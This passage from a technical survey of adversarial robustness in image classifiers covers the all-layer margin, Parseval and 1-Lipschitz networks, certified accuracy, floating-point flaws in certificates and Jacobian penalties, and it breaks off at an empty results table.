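The margin m_adv is positive exactly when the network classifies every permitted version of x correctly. It also changes no faster than the ordinary margin m_F when one approximates the layers, so the same proof gives a bound on robust test error for networks with zero robust training error, with m_adv in place of m_F. In the Jacobian version, each quantity takes its worst value over the permitted perturbations.

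The theorem concerns how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones, not how to make the training images robust. A more general version allows mistakes on the training images and adds one and a half times the robust training error to the bound, so it is of little use for a network that an attacker can fool on half of them. Robust training error here means the true worst-case error, not the error under an attack such as PGD.

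### Training with all-layer perturbations

All-layer margin optimisation (AMO) is Wei and Ma's method for enlarging the margin. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Set every δᵢ to zero and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbations.
2. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty λ on the size of δ.
3. Run the batch again with the perturbations in place, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

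Here each perturbation is proportional to its layer's output, whereas the theory uses the layer's input. This small change also removes the rescaling problem of ordinary hidden margins, because multiplying a representation by 1,000 multiplies its perturbation by 1,000 too.

Step 2 can be repeated, but the main experiments used a single step of size 0.01, and more steps made little difference. Because δ starts at zero, the penalty has nothing to shrink in a single step, so λ drops out and δ is 0.01 times the gradient. To first order, training on the perturbed loss adds 0.005‖∇_δ loss‖² to the ordinary loss. AMO therefore directly discourages sensitivity at the hidden layers, whereas the loss of Elsayed and colleagues does not when it treats the gradient norm as a constant. But the gradient nearly vanishes on images the network already classifies with confidence, so AMO does little to enlarge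 their margins.

Wei and Ma trained wide residual networks with 16 and 28 layers and perturbed the output of the convolutional layers in each block. The table gives the error on unperturbed validation images.

| Dataset and setting | 16 layers, ordinary | 16 layers, AMO | 28 layers, ordinary | 28 layers, AMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.15% | 3.42% | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, no data augmentation | 9.59% | 6.74% | 8.28% | 6.47% |
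| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 9.43% | 6.72% | 8.17% | 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.12% | 19.14% | 18.85% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100, no data augmentation | 31.94% | 26.09% | 30.04% | 24.67% |

AMO helped in every case, and it helped most where the training data were poorest. It also lowered the CIFAR-10 error of VGG-19, a network without residual connections, from 5.66% to 5.06%. Each figure in the table is the best validation error during a single run, so both methods look somewhat better than they are, and the variation between runs is unknown.

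Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, reduced error much less. With a tuned dropout rate, the 16-layer network had 4.04% error on CIFAR-10 and the 28-layer network had 3.52%. Wei and Ma take this as evidence for training on worst-case rather than random perturbations.

These results all concern generalisation, and Wei and Ma did not test the networks in the table against adversarial attacks. They also report errors rather than margins, so the link between a larger all-layer margin and better accuracy remains an inference.

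For robustness, they combined AMO with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and updated the image and the hidden perturbations together. The attack used 50 PGD steps, ten random restarts and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Compared with PGD training alone, robust error fell from 48.75% to 45.94% with 16 layers and from 45.47% to 42.38% with 28 layers. The 16-layer comparison is cleaner, because the 28-layer network used a different batch size, learning rate and weight decay from its baseline.

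AMO's gain of about three points against a fairly thorough PGD attack is useful, but it doesn't show whether AMO made images harder to attack in general or helped robustness on the training images carry over to new ones. The robust error on the training images would help to tell these apart, but Wei and Ma don't report it. They also didn't attack a network trained with AMO alone, so their results give no evidence that perturbing hidden layers can replace adversarial training.

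### Predicting test error

The NeurIPS 2020 conference ran a competition to predict networks' test error from their weights and training data. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, entered several measures, including the all-layer margin, which they approximated by gradient ascent. The competition scored each measure by how much information it gave about generalisation error after accounting for settings such as depth, and higher scores are better.

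| Measure | Public tasks | Development tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-layer margin | 12.79 | 3.30 | 2.50 |
| Input margin | 1.93 | 7.36 | 1.34 |
| Output margin combined with Jacobians | 2.81 | 9.38 | 4.01 |
| Stability of each layer under random noise | 2.66 | 1.45 | 6.51 |

The all-layer margin's high public score comes almost entirely from one task, where it scored 24.36; it scored 1.23 on the other. On the private tasks, which entrants could not tune for, it scored higher than the input margin but lower than a measure based on random noise. This result is disappointing for the margin as a predictor, but it doesn't refute the bound, because the gradient search may have missed smaller perturbations and Morwani and colleagues did not divide the margin by the layers' complexities.

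The input margin is the clearest example of a robustness measure that does not reliably predict generalisation. It measures robustness exactly for a given image, but *Input margins can predict generalization too* found several settings in which it fails to predict generalisation, while a modified version does well.

Some theorems derive generalisation from robustness, but their bounds are weak for images. Guo and Zhang describe one that divides the space of examples into K regions within which the loss varies little. If the maximum loss is 1 and the confidence term is left out, the bound on the gap between training and test loss includes √(2K ln 2 / n), where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 images, this term is below 1 only if K is below about 36,000. Splitting each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values into just high and low would create 2³⁰⁷² regions.

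### Other ways of perturbing hidden layers

Perturbing hidden layers during training predates AMO. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) pushed intermediate activations towards a wrong class to improve ordinary test accuracy. More recent evidence suggests that perturbing every layer may be unnecessary in training, even if the proof requires it. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) tested learned perturbations in a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and found that the best single layer to perturb was fairly deep in the network. Perturbing several layers was only marginally better and required about 2.5 times as much training.

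Other work perturbs hidden layers to improve robustness. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that PGD-trained classifiers resist changes to the image, but their hidden layers remain highly vulnerable when perturbed directly. Training against these hidden perturbations improved accuracy under attack on five image datasets. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) perturbs the image and chosen hidden layers together in a single step, to limit the computation that adversarial training needs.

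An attacker who controls only the image cannot produce every hidden perturbation, so some of this training guards against changes that never occur. It may still help against unanticipated attacks. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) fine-tuned a 50-layer ImageNet network for one epoch with adversarial perturbations near its last layer, then tested it on 18 kinds of attack absent from training. These perturbations gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than perturbing the image or adding random noise to the hidden layer. Ordinary adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness to the new attacks.

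The direction of the hidden perturbation also matters. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) recorded how attacks and corruptions moved the activations at one hidden layer of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. They added random noise at that layer with the same pattern of variation as these movements, froze the layers up to it and retrained the rest on clean images. Because those layers were frozen, retraining can change the hidden margin d in d/K but not K.

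At ε = 0.16, the network without noise classified no images correctly under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Noise of equal strength in every direction raised accuracy to 4%, and noise of the same total strength in the recorded pattern raised it to 33%. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 30% without noise, 29% with equal noise and 64% with the recorded pattern. A hidden margin seems most useful in the directions that disturbances to the image produce, whereas a plain Euclidean margin treats all directions alike.

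Noise patterns taken from one white-box attack worked about equally well against other white-box attacks, but those taken from one corruption mostly failed on other corruptions. Stronger noise lowered clean accuracy. Random noise can also weaken gradient-based attacks unless the attacker averages over many draws, so the AutoPGD figures may overstate robustness. Ordinary adversarial training still did better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for the patterned noise. Preble and colleagues did not try noise at several layers at once.

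## Parseval networks and the 1-Lipschitz networks that followed

Most of the methods so far are meant to widen the margin d in the guarantee d/K, or to keep it from collapsing. Parseval networks instead limit K, the factor by which layers can stretch distances. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse et al., 2017) introduced a penalty that keeps the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer close to 1. Later networks replaced the penalty with layers that cannot stretch distances. These layers make it possible to prove that no perturbation below a given length changes the network's prediction. The Laplacian penalty, the hidden-layer loss and AMO cannot provide such a proof.

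### A penalty for orthogonal weights

If the rows of a weight matrix W have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, all its singular values equal 1 and it never stretches a vector. A square matrix of this kind is orthogonal. It rotates or reflects its input and preserves every distance. Mathematicians call the non-square version a Parseval tight frame, hence the name. The condition is WWᵀ = I, and the penalty measures how far W is from meeting it:

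R(W) = (β/2)‖WWᵀ − I‖².

Minimising this fully after every training step would take too long, so the algorithm takes a single extra step (with constant factors absorbed into β):

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step leaves the singular vectors of W unchanged and changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above 1 shrink and those below 1 grow. In large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues save time by applying the step to a random 30% of the rows.

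Convolutional layers need an extra correction because they apply one small weight matrix to every overlapping patch of the input. With a window of 2k + 1 positions, each input value appears in up to 2k + 1 patches, so collecting the patches can multiply the input's Euclidean norm by up to √(2k + 1). Parseval networks divide the layer's output by this factor. For a 3-by-3 window on an image, each value appears in up to 9 patches, so the factor is 3.

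Residual blocks, which compute x + φ(x), can double distances even if φ has Lipschitz constant 1. Parseval networks instead use a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)φ(x), with a learned α kept between 0 and 1, so the block's constant is at most 1. The last layer has only ordinary weight decay, so the constant of the whole network is not held to 1, but rescaling that layer would not move the decision boundary.

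Cisse and colleagues tested 28-layer wide residual networks against FGSM. They measured the attack's strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, so 40 dB means the perturbation's L2 norm is a hundredth of the image's.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Ratio 50 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6% | 90.2% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
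| CIFAR-10, FGSM training | 95.5% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 96.1% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.7% | 65.8% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7% | 72.4% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM training | 79.2% | 67.1% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.2% | 73.4% | 58.9% | 39.6% |

Parseval training raised accuracy on clean images and at every attack strength. Against the strongest attack, however, adversarial training helped far more, and adding Parseval training to it on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by 12 points. The averaging in residual blocks also contributed to the gains, since with orthogonal weights alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33 was 61.4%, lower than the ordinary network's.

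The residual networks were tested only against this one-step attack, which is weak enough to leave an undefended network with 67% accuracy. When Lassance and colleagues ran twenty steps of PGD at about the same strength on their own Parseval network, its accuracy was 1.7%. The original results are therefore poor evidence of robustness to a determined attacker.

### Why the penalty falls short

For CIFAR images, the Parseval step used β = 0.0003, which moves a singular value of 1.1 only to about 1.0999. The classification loss also changes the weights, independently of the constraint, and the singular value settles where the two effects balance. If the loss raises it by 0.00003 per step, the balance lies at about 1.05. In a 28-layer network with every layer at 1.05, the product bound is nearly 4.

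Repeating the step would fix this. Brau and colleagues note that with β = 1/2 the Parseval step is the same as Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie's method for making a matrix orthogonal. Four steps with this β take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. But training would have to repeat the procedure for every layer after every weight update, which in practice limits it to a few steps.

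One can still measure the spectral norms after training and use their product as a valid bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The guarantee then shrinks by whatever factor remains despite the penalty, which is nearly 4 in the example.

### Building orthogonality into the weights

One way to meet the constraint exactly is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For example, A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and the matrix exponential

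exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is then orthogonal, because its transpose exp(−A) is also its inverse. In two dimensions, A has a single free number t, and exp(A) is the rotation by the angle t. Gradient descent can change θ freely without ever breaking the constraint.

Other formulas also produce orthogonal matrices. BRONet, a 2025 network by Bo-Han Lai and colleagues, uses I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reflects the input across a subspace. Some layers only guarantee that no singular value exceeds 1. The simplest of these divides W by its spectral norm. This brings the largest singular value to 1 but divides all the others by the same factor, so the layer may contract most directions heavily.

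Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because an orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal operation. Several methods, including BRONet, use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into a small matrix for each spatial frequency. They make each matrix orthogonal and transform the result back. This adds two transforms per layer. Each training step also has to compute the weights from their formula and backpropagate through it.

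### Optimising along the set of orthogonal matrices

The alternative is to start with an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step leaves the set of orthogonal matrices, much as a straight step on a globe leaves its surface. Manifold optimisation first removes the part of the gradient that points off the set. What remains corresponds to a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and the update is

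W ← W exp(A).

Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. The exponential normally takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps. When A is smaller than 0.05, *LipNeXt* stops the series after A²/2, so the first omitted term is at most about 0.00002. Larger steps use more terms. Errors still accumulate, so the algorithm replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.

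LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

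The attention layers of a standard transformer could not replace the convolutions, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of its inputs, called tokens, and computes the weights from products of those tokens. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, R and −R, and all the learned matrices are 1. The output for the first token is 0, but it changes at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3 as that token moves. The rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no single constant bounds this rate for all inputs.

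Some variants of self-attention replace the dot product with a squared distance or a scaled cosine similarity, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. The bound for squared distances gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From output margin to certificate

Suppose that the vector of scores f has Lipschitz constant L and that class y has the highest score at x. A perturbation δ changes the scores by Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of y over a rival class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j, and

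|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖.

The √2 appears because the shortest way to a tie moves both scores. Scores of 3 and 1 meet at 2, so a change of length √(1² + 1²) = √2 closes a gap of 2. If M is the output margin, no perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. This is the d/K argument with the network split at its output, where M/√2 is the distance from the score vector to the nearest tie. The calculation needs only one forward pass.

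The formula explains the CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues. The ResNet-56's margin of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103. The 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24, more than three times that distance. It needed a margin of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34 to do so, about a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

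Treating each pair of classes separately can tighten the certificate. If the final layer has weight vectors w_y and w_j and the earlier layers have constant K, the lead of class y over class j changes at a rate of at most K‖w_y − w_j‖. This is never more than √2 times the product bound and is often less. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses pairwise bounds during training, but acknowledges that they become computationally demanding with many classes or very deep networks, and that a global constant can still be too conservative because the network may be much flatter near a given image than elsewhere.

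These certificates take little compute, which makes them practical for larger tasks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies them to networks that assign a class to every pixel, for example in street scenes. Each correctly classified pixel has its own certified radius, and an attacker has to divide a limited perturbation among the pixels. The squared radii of the pixels that change class can add up to at most the square of the perturbation's length. If three pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the perturbation may have length 0.25, at most two of them can change, because the squares of the first two radii add up to 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.0625, and adding the third brings the total to 0.14.

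This takes less than a tenth of a second for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. Massena and colleagues found it about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

### Losses for a limited margin

A 1-Lipschitz network may predict correctly and still have almost useless certificates, because the constraint does not make the output margin large. Ordinary cross-entropy also works poorly with such small scores. If the correct class leads nine other classes, all tied, by 0.34, softmax gives it a probability of only 13.5%, so the loss is high even though the image is well classified. Multiplying all the scores by 30 before the softmax raises the probability to 99.97%, and training can then focus on harder images.

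Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that earlier 1-Lipschitz networks had poor accuracy partly because this scale was left at its default of 1. A larger scale favours accuracy over wide certificates. With a well-chosen scale or margin, a small network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Several losses aim directly at a chosen radius ε. An image has a certificate at that radius if M > √2 · Lε, so a hinge loss can penalise any shortfall:

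max(0, √2 · Lε − M).

Lipschitz-margin training, which Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a smooth version. It subtracts √2 · Lε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, this is about 0.2, so the correct logit must exceed every other logit by more than 0.2 for the loss to be low.

GloRo, from Klas Leino and colleagues (2021), adds an extra class for "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · Lε. When √2 · Lε is 0.2, for example, top scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give the extra class the highest score, 0.6, so the image is not certified. If the runner-up scores only 0.2, the extra class scores 0.4, which is below 0.5, and the image is certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes then rewards predictions that are both correct and certified.

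EMMA, a later loss, sets the required margin for each image according to its closest competing class, instead of requiring the full radius against every class. BRONet's logit-annealing loss gives less reward for increasing the margin of images already well above the target. Brau and colleagues describe this as freeing the network's limited capacity for the many images that still lack a certificate.

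### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is usually reported for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, or about 0.141. A perturbation of that length can change one colour value by 36 of the 255 steps in its range, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each. An attack allowed to change every value by 8/255 can produce a perturbation about twelve times as long. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0025 typically reaches the certified length, so the certificate covers only noise too faint to see. The network may resist much stronger noise, because random directions rarely lead straight to the boundary, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

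The following table compares LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, including LiResNet, a convolutional network from 2023. "Generated" means training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, generated | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% |
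| CIFAR-10, 36/255, generated | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 36/255, generated | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two LipNeXt results on ImageNet come from separate networks. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

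LipNeXt improves on BRONet throughout, but it is much larger. On ImageNet it has two billion parameters, compared with BRONet's 86 million, and BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a percentage point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy. Size helps less at larger radii. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated CIFAR-10 images, raised clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% but certified accuracy at radius 108/255 only from 54.9% to 55.8%.

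More data seems at least as important. For the 256-million-parameter network, generated images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%. Without these images, enlarging the network further improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show in *LiST* how the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on L, the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with various values of L. They then tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at a radius of 0.5 and computed certificates at a radius of 36/255.

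| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |
| PGD training | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Raising L has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network. Clean accuracy rose with L throughout. The network with the strictest limit, L = 1, was not the most robust, because it misclassified too many clean images. At L = 128, the certificates covered fewer than 1% of images at a radius of 0.141, yet strong attacks at a radius of 0.5 still failed on a third of the images, so the certificates evidently far underestimated the network's robustness.

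LiST chooses L automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the divisor T for the scores that best matches confidence to accuracy, then replaces L with L/T. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, with 86.6% clean and 34.5% certified accuracy. Adding a handicap of 3 to the loss gave 76.9% and 63.1%, again with well-calibrated confidence. That network resisted AutoAttack on 53.0% of images, the best result among the Lipschitz networks but nine points below PGD training, so in this comparison the advantage of the Lipschitz constraint over adversarial training was its guarantee of robustness.

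### Does the constraint limit what a network can learn?

Lassance and colleagues object that a network that contracts distances everywhere cannot separate the classes. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) make a narrower criticism in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They show that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, but find theoretical and practical limits in the methods then available for computing the Lipschitz constant.

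Béthune and colleagues use rescaling to answer the broad objection that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant restricts the decision boundaries it can represent. Any ordinary network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, and g/L is a 1-Lipschitz network with the same boundary. The limit therefore affects how steeply the scores can change, but not the shape of the boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires a very complicated boundary.

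This shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can separate the classes, but not that it can do so with useful certificates. Rescaling does not change how fragile a network is, and a network that has memorised random labels may have very small certified radii.

The objection also has some practical force against layers that contract strongly. If each of 28 layers halves every distance, the classes end up about 268 million times closer together. They are still separate in exact arithmetic, but a rounding error in a late layer could exceed the distance between them. Orthogonal layers avoid this because they preserve distances.

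Parseval training already had an effect of this kind, preserving variation in the data that ordinary training discarded. Cisse and colleagues counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 99% of the variance at the third hidden layer of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary training used 0.5% of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, or about ten, while Parseval training used 82%.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and a spectral norm of at most 1 in each layer cannot represent the absolute value |x|, even though |x| is 1-Lipschitz. The first layer can send x to (x/√2, −x/√2), ReLU keeps whichever entry is positive, and the output layer multiplies it by at most 1/√2, which gives |x|/2. No other choice of weights gives a steeper function that is symmetric about zero, so the network reaches only half the slope that the product bound of 1 permits.

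GroupSort, an activation function by Cem Anil and colleagues, solves this by sorting the values within small groups. It turns the pair above into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitable weight limits can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Their proof measures distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, so it does not carry over directly to the Euclidean certificates above.

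A 2025 theorem by Davide Murari and colleagues covers 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU, so ReLU is not ruled out. Both results apply to functions with a single output, which is enough for classification into two classes. According to Brau and colleagues, the general case with several outputs remains open.

A function that a network can represent may still be hard to learn. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke known as the law of robustness. Under certain assumptions about the data, fitting n examples of dimension d with a bounded Lipschitz constant requires many more than nd parameters, far more than fitting them without the bound. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. This number is only a rough guide because images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, but the theorem is consistent with LipNeXt's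 improvement with size.

1-Lipschitz networks also face a trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness that no architecture removes. Béthune and colleagues show that, among the most accurate two-class 1-Lipschitz classifiers, the one with the best certificates outputs the exact signed distance to the decision boundary. Accepting more mistakes can raise the average certified radius further.

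On balance, contraction does not prevent classification, but the constraint still makes high accuracy harder to reach in practice. LipNeXt achieves 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to that of ordinary networks, with the help of generated images and half a billion parameters. On ImageNet it achieves 57.0%, about 21 points below the networks that Elsayed and colleagues trained in 2018.

### Certificates that fail in practice

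The proof behind a certificate assumes a correct value for L and exact arithmetic. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier certification programs had exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the GloRo software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58. Brau and colleagues report that attacks within this radius succeeded on a larger share.

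Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, is one cause of error. It applies the matrix repeatedly to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector can stretch by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. For example, suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Its spectral norm is 10, but if the iteration stops at the vector (0.1, 1), the estimate is 1.41, and every certificate that uses it is seven times too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it avoids this problem.

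Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and proved the program correct. But their proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Real networks round after every operation, and rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are, so the network as it runs is not a Lipschitz function.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much floating-point execution matters for these certificates. In three normally trained networks, false certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a PGD search found no false certificates among the test images.

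An attacker who can alter the weights can make the problem serious. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz constant the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers produce large rounding errors. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within that radius that changed the prediction. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

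The remedy is to bound the rounding error separately and require the margin to exceed both the usual Lipschitz term and this bound. Murray found that this check takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates found in these tests. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. Rounding error may become a more pressing problem as networks use fewer bits. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the entire pipeline.

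## Penalties on gradients and curvature

The Lipschitz constraints in Parseval networks and their successors apply to every input, including images unlike any the network will receive. A looser approach smooths the network only near its training examples, by penalising either the size of its Jacobian or its curvature, the rate at which its derivatives change. A layer may then stretch distances as long as later layers cancel the stretching. In the toy network whose two layers each have spectral norm 10 but undo each other, the Jacobian has spectral norm 1, so a penalty on the Jacobian would not discourage the large norms of the individual layers.

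### From the Jacobian to the input margin

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, set out to explain why deep networks classify unseen images well. They observed that the change in a network's output between two points equals the displacement multiplied by the average Jacobian along the line joining them. If M is the output margin at x, it follows that

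m(x) ≥ M / (√2 · max ‖J(x′)‖),

where the maximum covers all points x′ within m(x) of x. (The published formula multiplies M by √2 instead of dividing, which makes the bound twice too large.)

One can replace the local maximum with the product of the layers' spectral norms or of their Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Either replacement weakens the bound, sometimes greatly. For four orthogonal layers of width 784, the product is 1 with spectral norms and about 615,000 with Frobenius norms.

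Sokolić and colleagues then combine the margin with the theorem based on dividing the input space into regions. If the images lie on a k-dimensional surface and every training image has a margin of at least γ, their bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to γ^(−k/2) and contains no term for depth or width. The bound is loose: with ten classes, 50,000 training images and k = 20, it falls below 100% only if γ exceeds about 1.3 times a constant that describes the size of the surface.

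According to the theory, the Jacobian should be kept small around each training image. The penalty is the average of ‖J(xᵢ)‖² over the training images, so it measures the Jacobian only at the images themselves. It uses the Frobenius norm because the spectral norm is harder to differentiate. Computing the penalty requires a separate gradient for every class, and it made training on MNIST ten times slower.

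Sokolić and colleagues therefore also tried a layer-by-layer version. For each layer, it penalises the squared length of the gradient of one randomly chosen output with respect to the layer's input, treating that input as fixed. With this penalty, training on ImageNet took 1.58 times as long. Rescaling can lower the terms at hidden layers without changing the classifier, just as it can inflate hidden margins, but it cannot lower the term for the input image. The table gives test accuracy with this version.

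| Dataset and network | Training data | Ordinary | Layer-wise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 22-layer wide ResNet | 2,500 images | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 22-layer wide ResNet | 10,000 images | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 22-layer wide ResNet | 50,000 images, augmented | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer ResNet | Full, not augmented | 28.3% | 35.7% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer ResNet | Full, augmented | 46.8% | 47.5% |

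The penalty helps most when data are scarce, and augmentation removes most of its benefit. Sokolić and colleagues did not test noise or attacks, so these results concern generalisation only.

In another of their experiments, on networks with normalised weights, the largest Jacobian norm on the training images fell as they added layers, while the largest norm on the test images rose. This hints at a weakness, because a small Jacobian at the training points does not guarantee a small one elsewhere.

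### Jacobian penalties against attacks

The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, |f_y − f_j| / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_j‖, explains why a smaller Jacobian should make a network harder to attack. If the scores stay the same, halving the gradient of their difference doubles the estimate. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) shows that the smallest estimate over all rival classes is at least M / (√2‖J‖), where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

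Shrinking the Jacobian moves the decision boundary farther from the data only if the scores stay the same. Dividing the last layer's weights by ten makes the Jacobian ten times smaller but leaves the boundary where it was. Cross-entropy discourages this rescaling, because smaller scores mean less confident predictions.

Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained their networks normally, then continued training with the penalty added. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average length of the DeepFool perturbation as a percentage of the image's length. It also includes two rival penalties, the input-gradient penalty, which acts on the gradient of the loss, and the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the differences between the gradients of every pair of scores.

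| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
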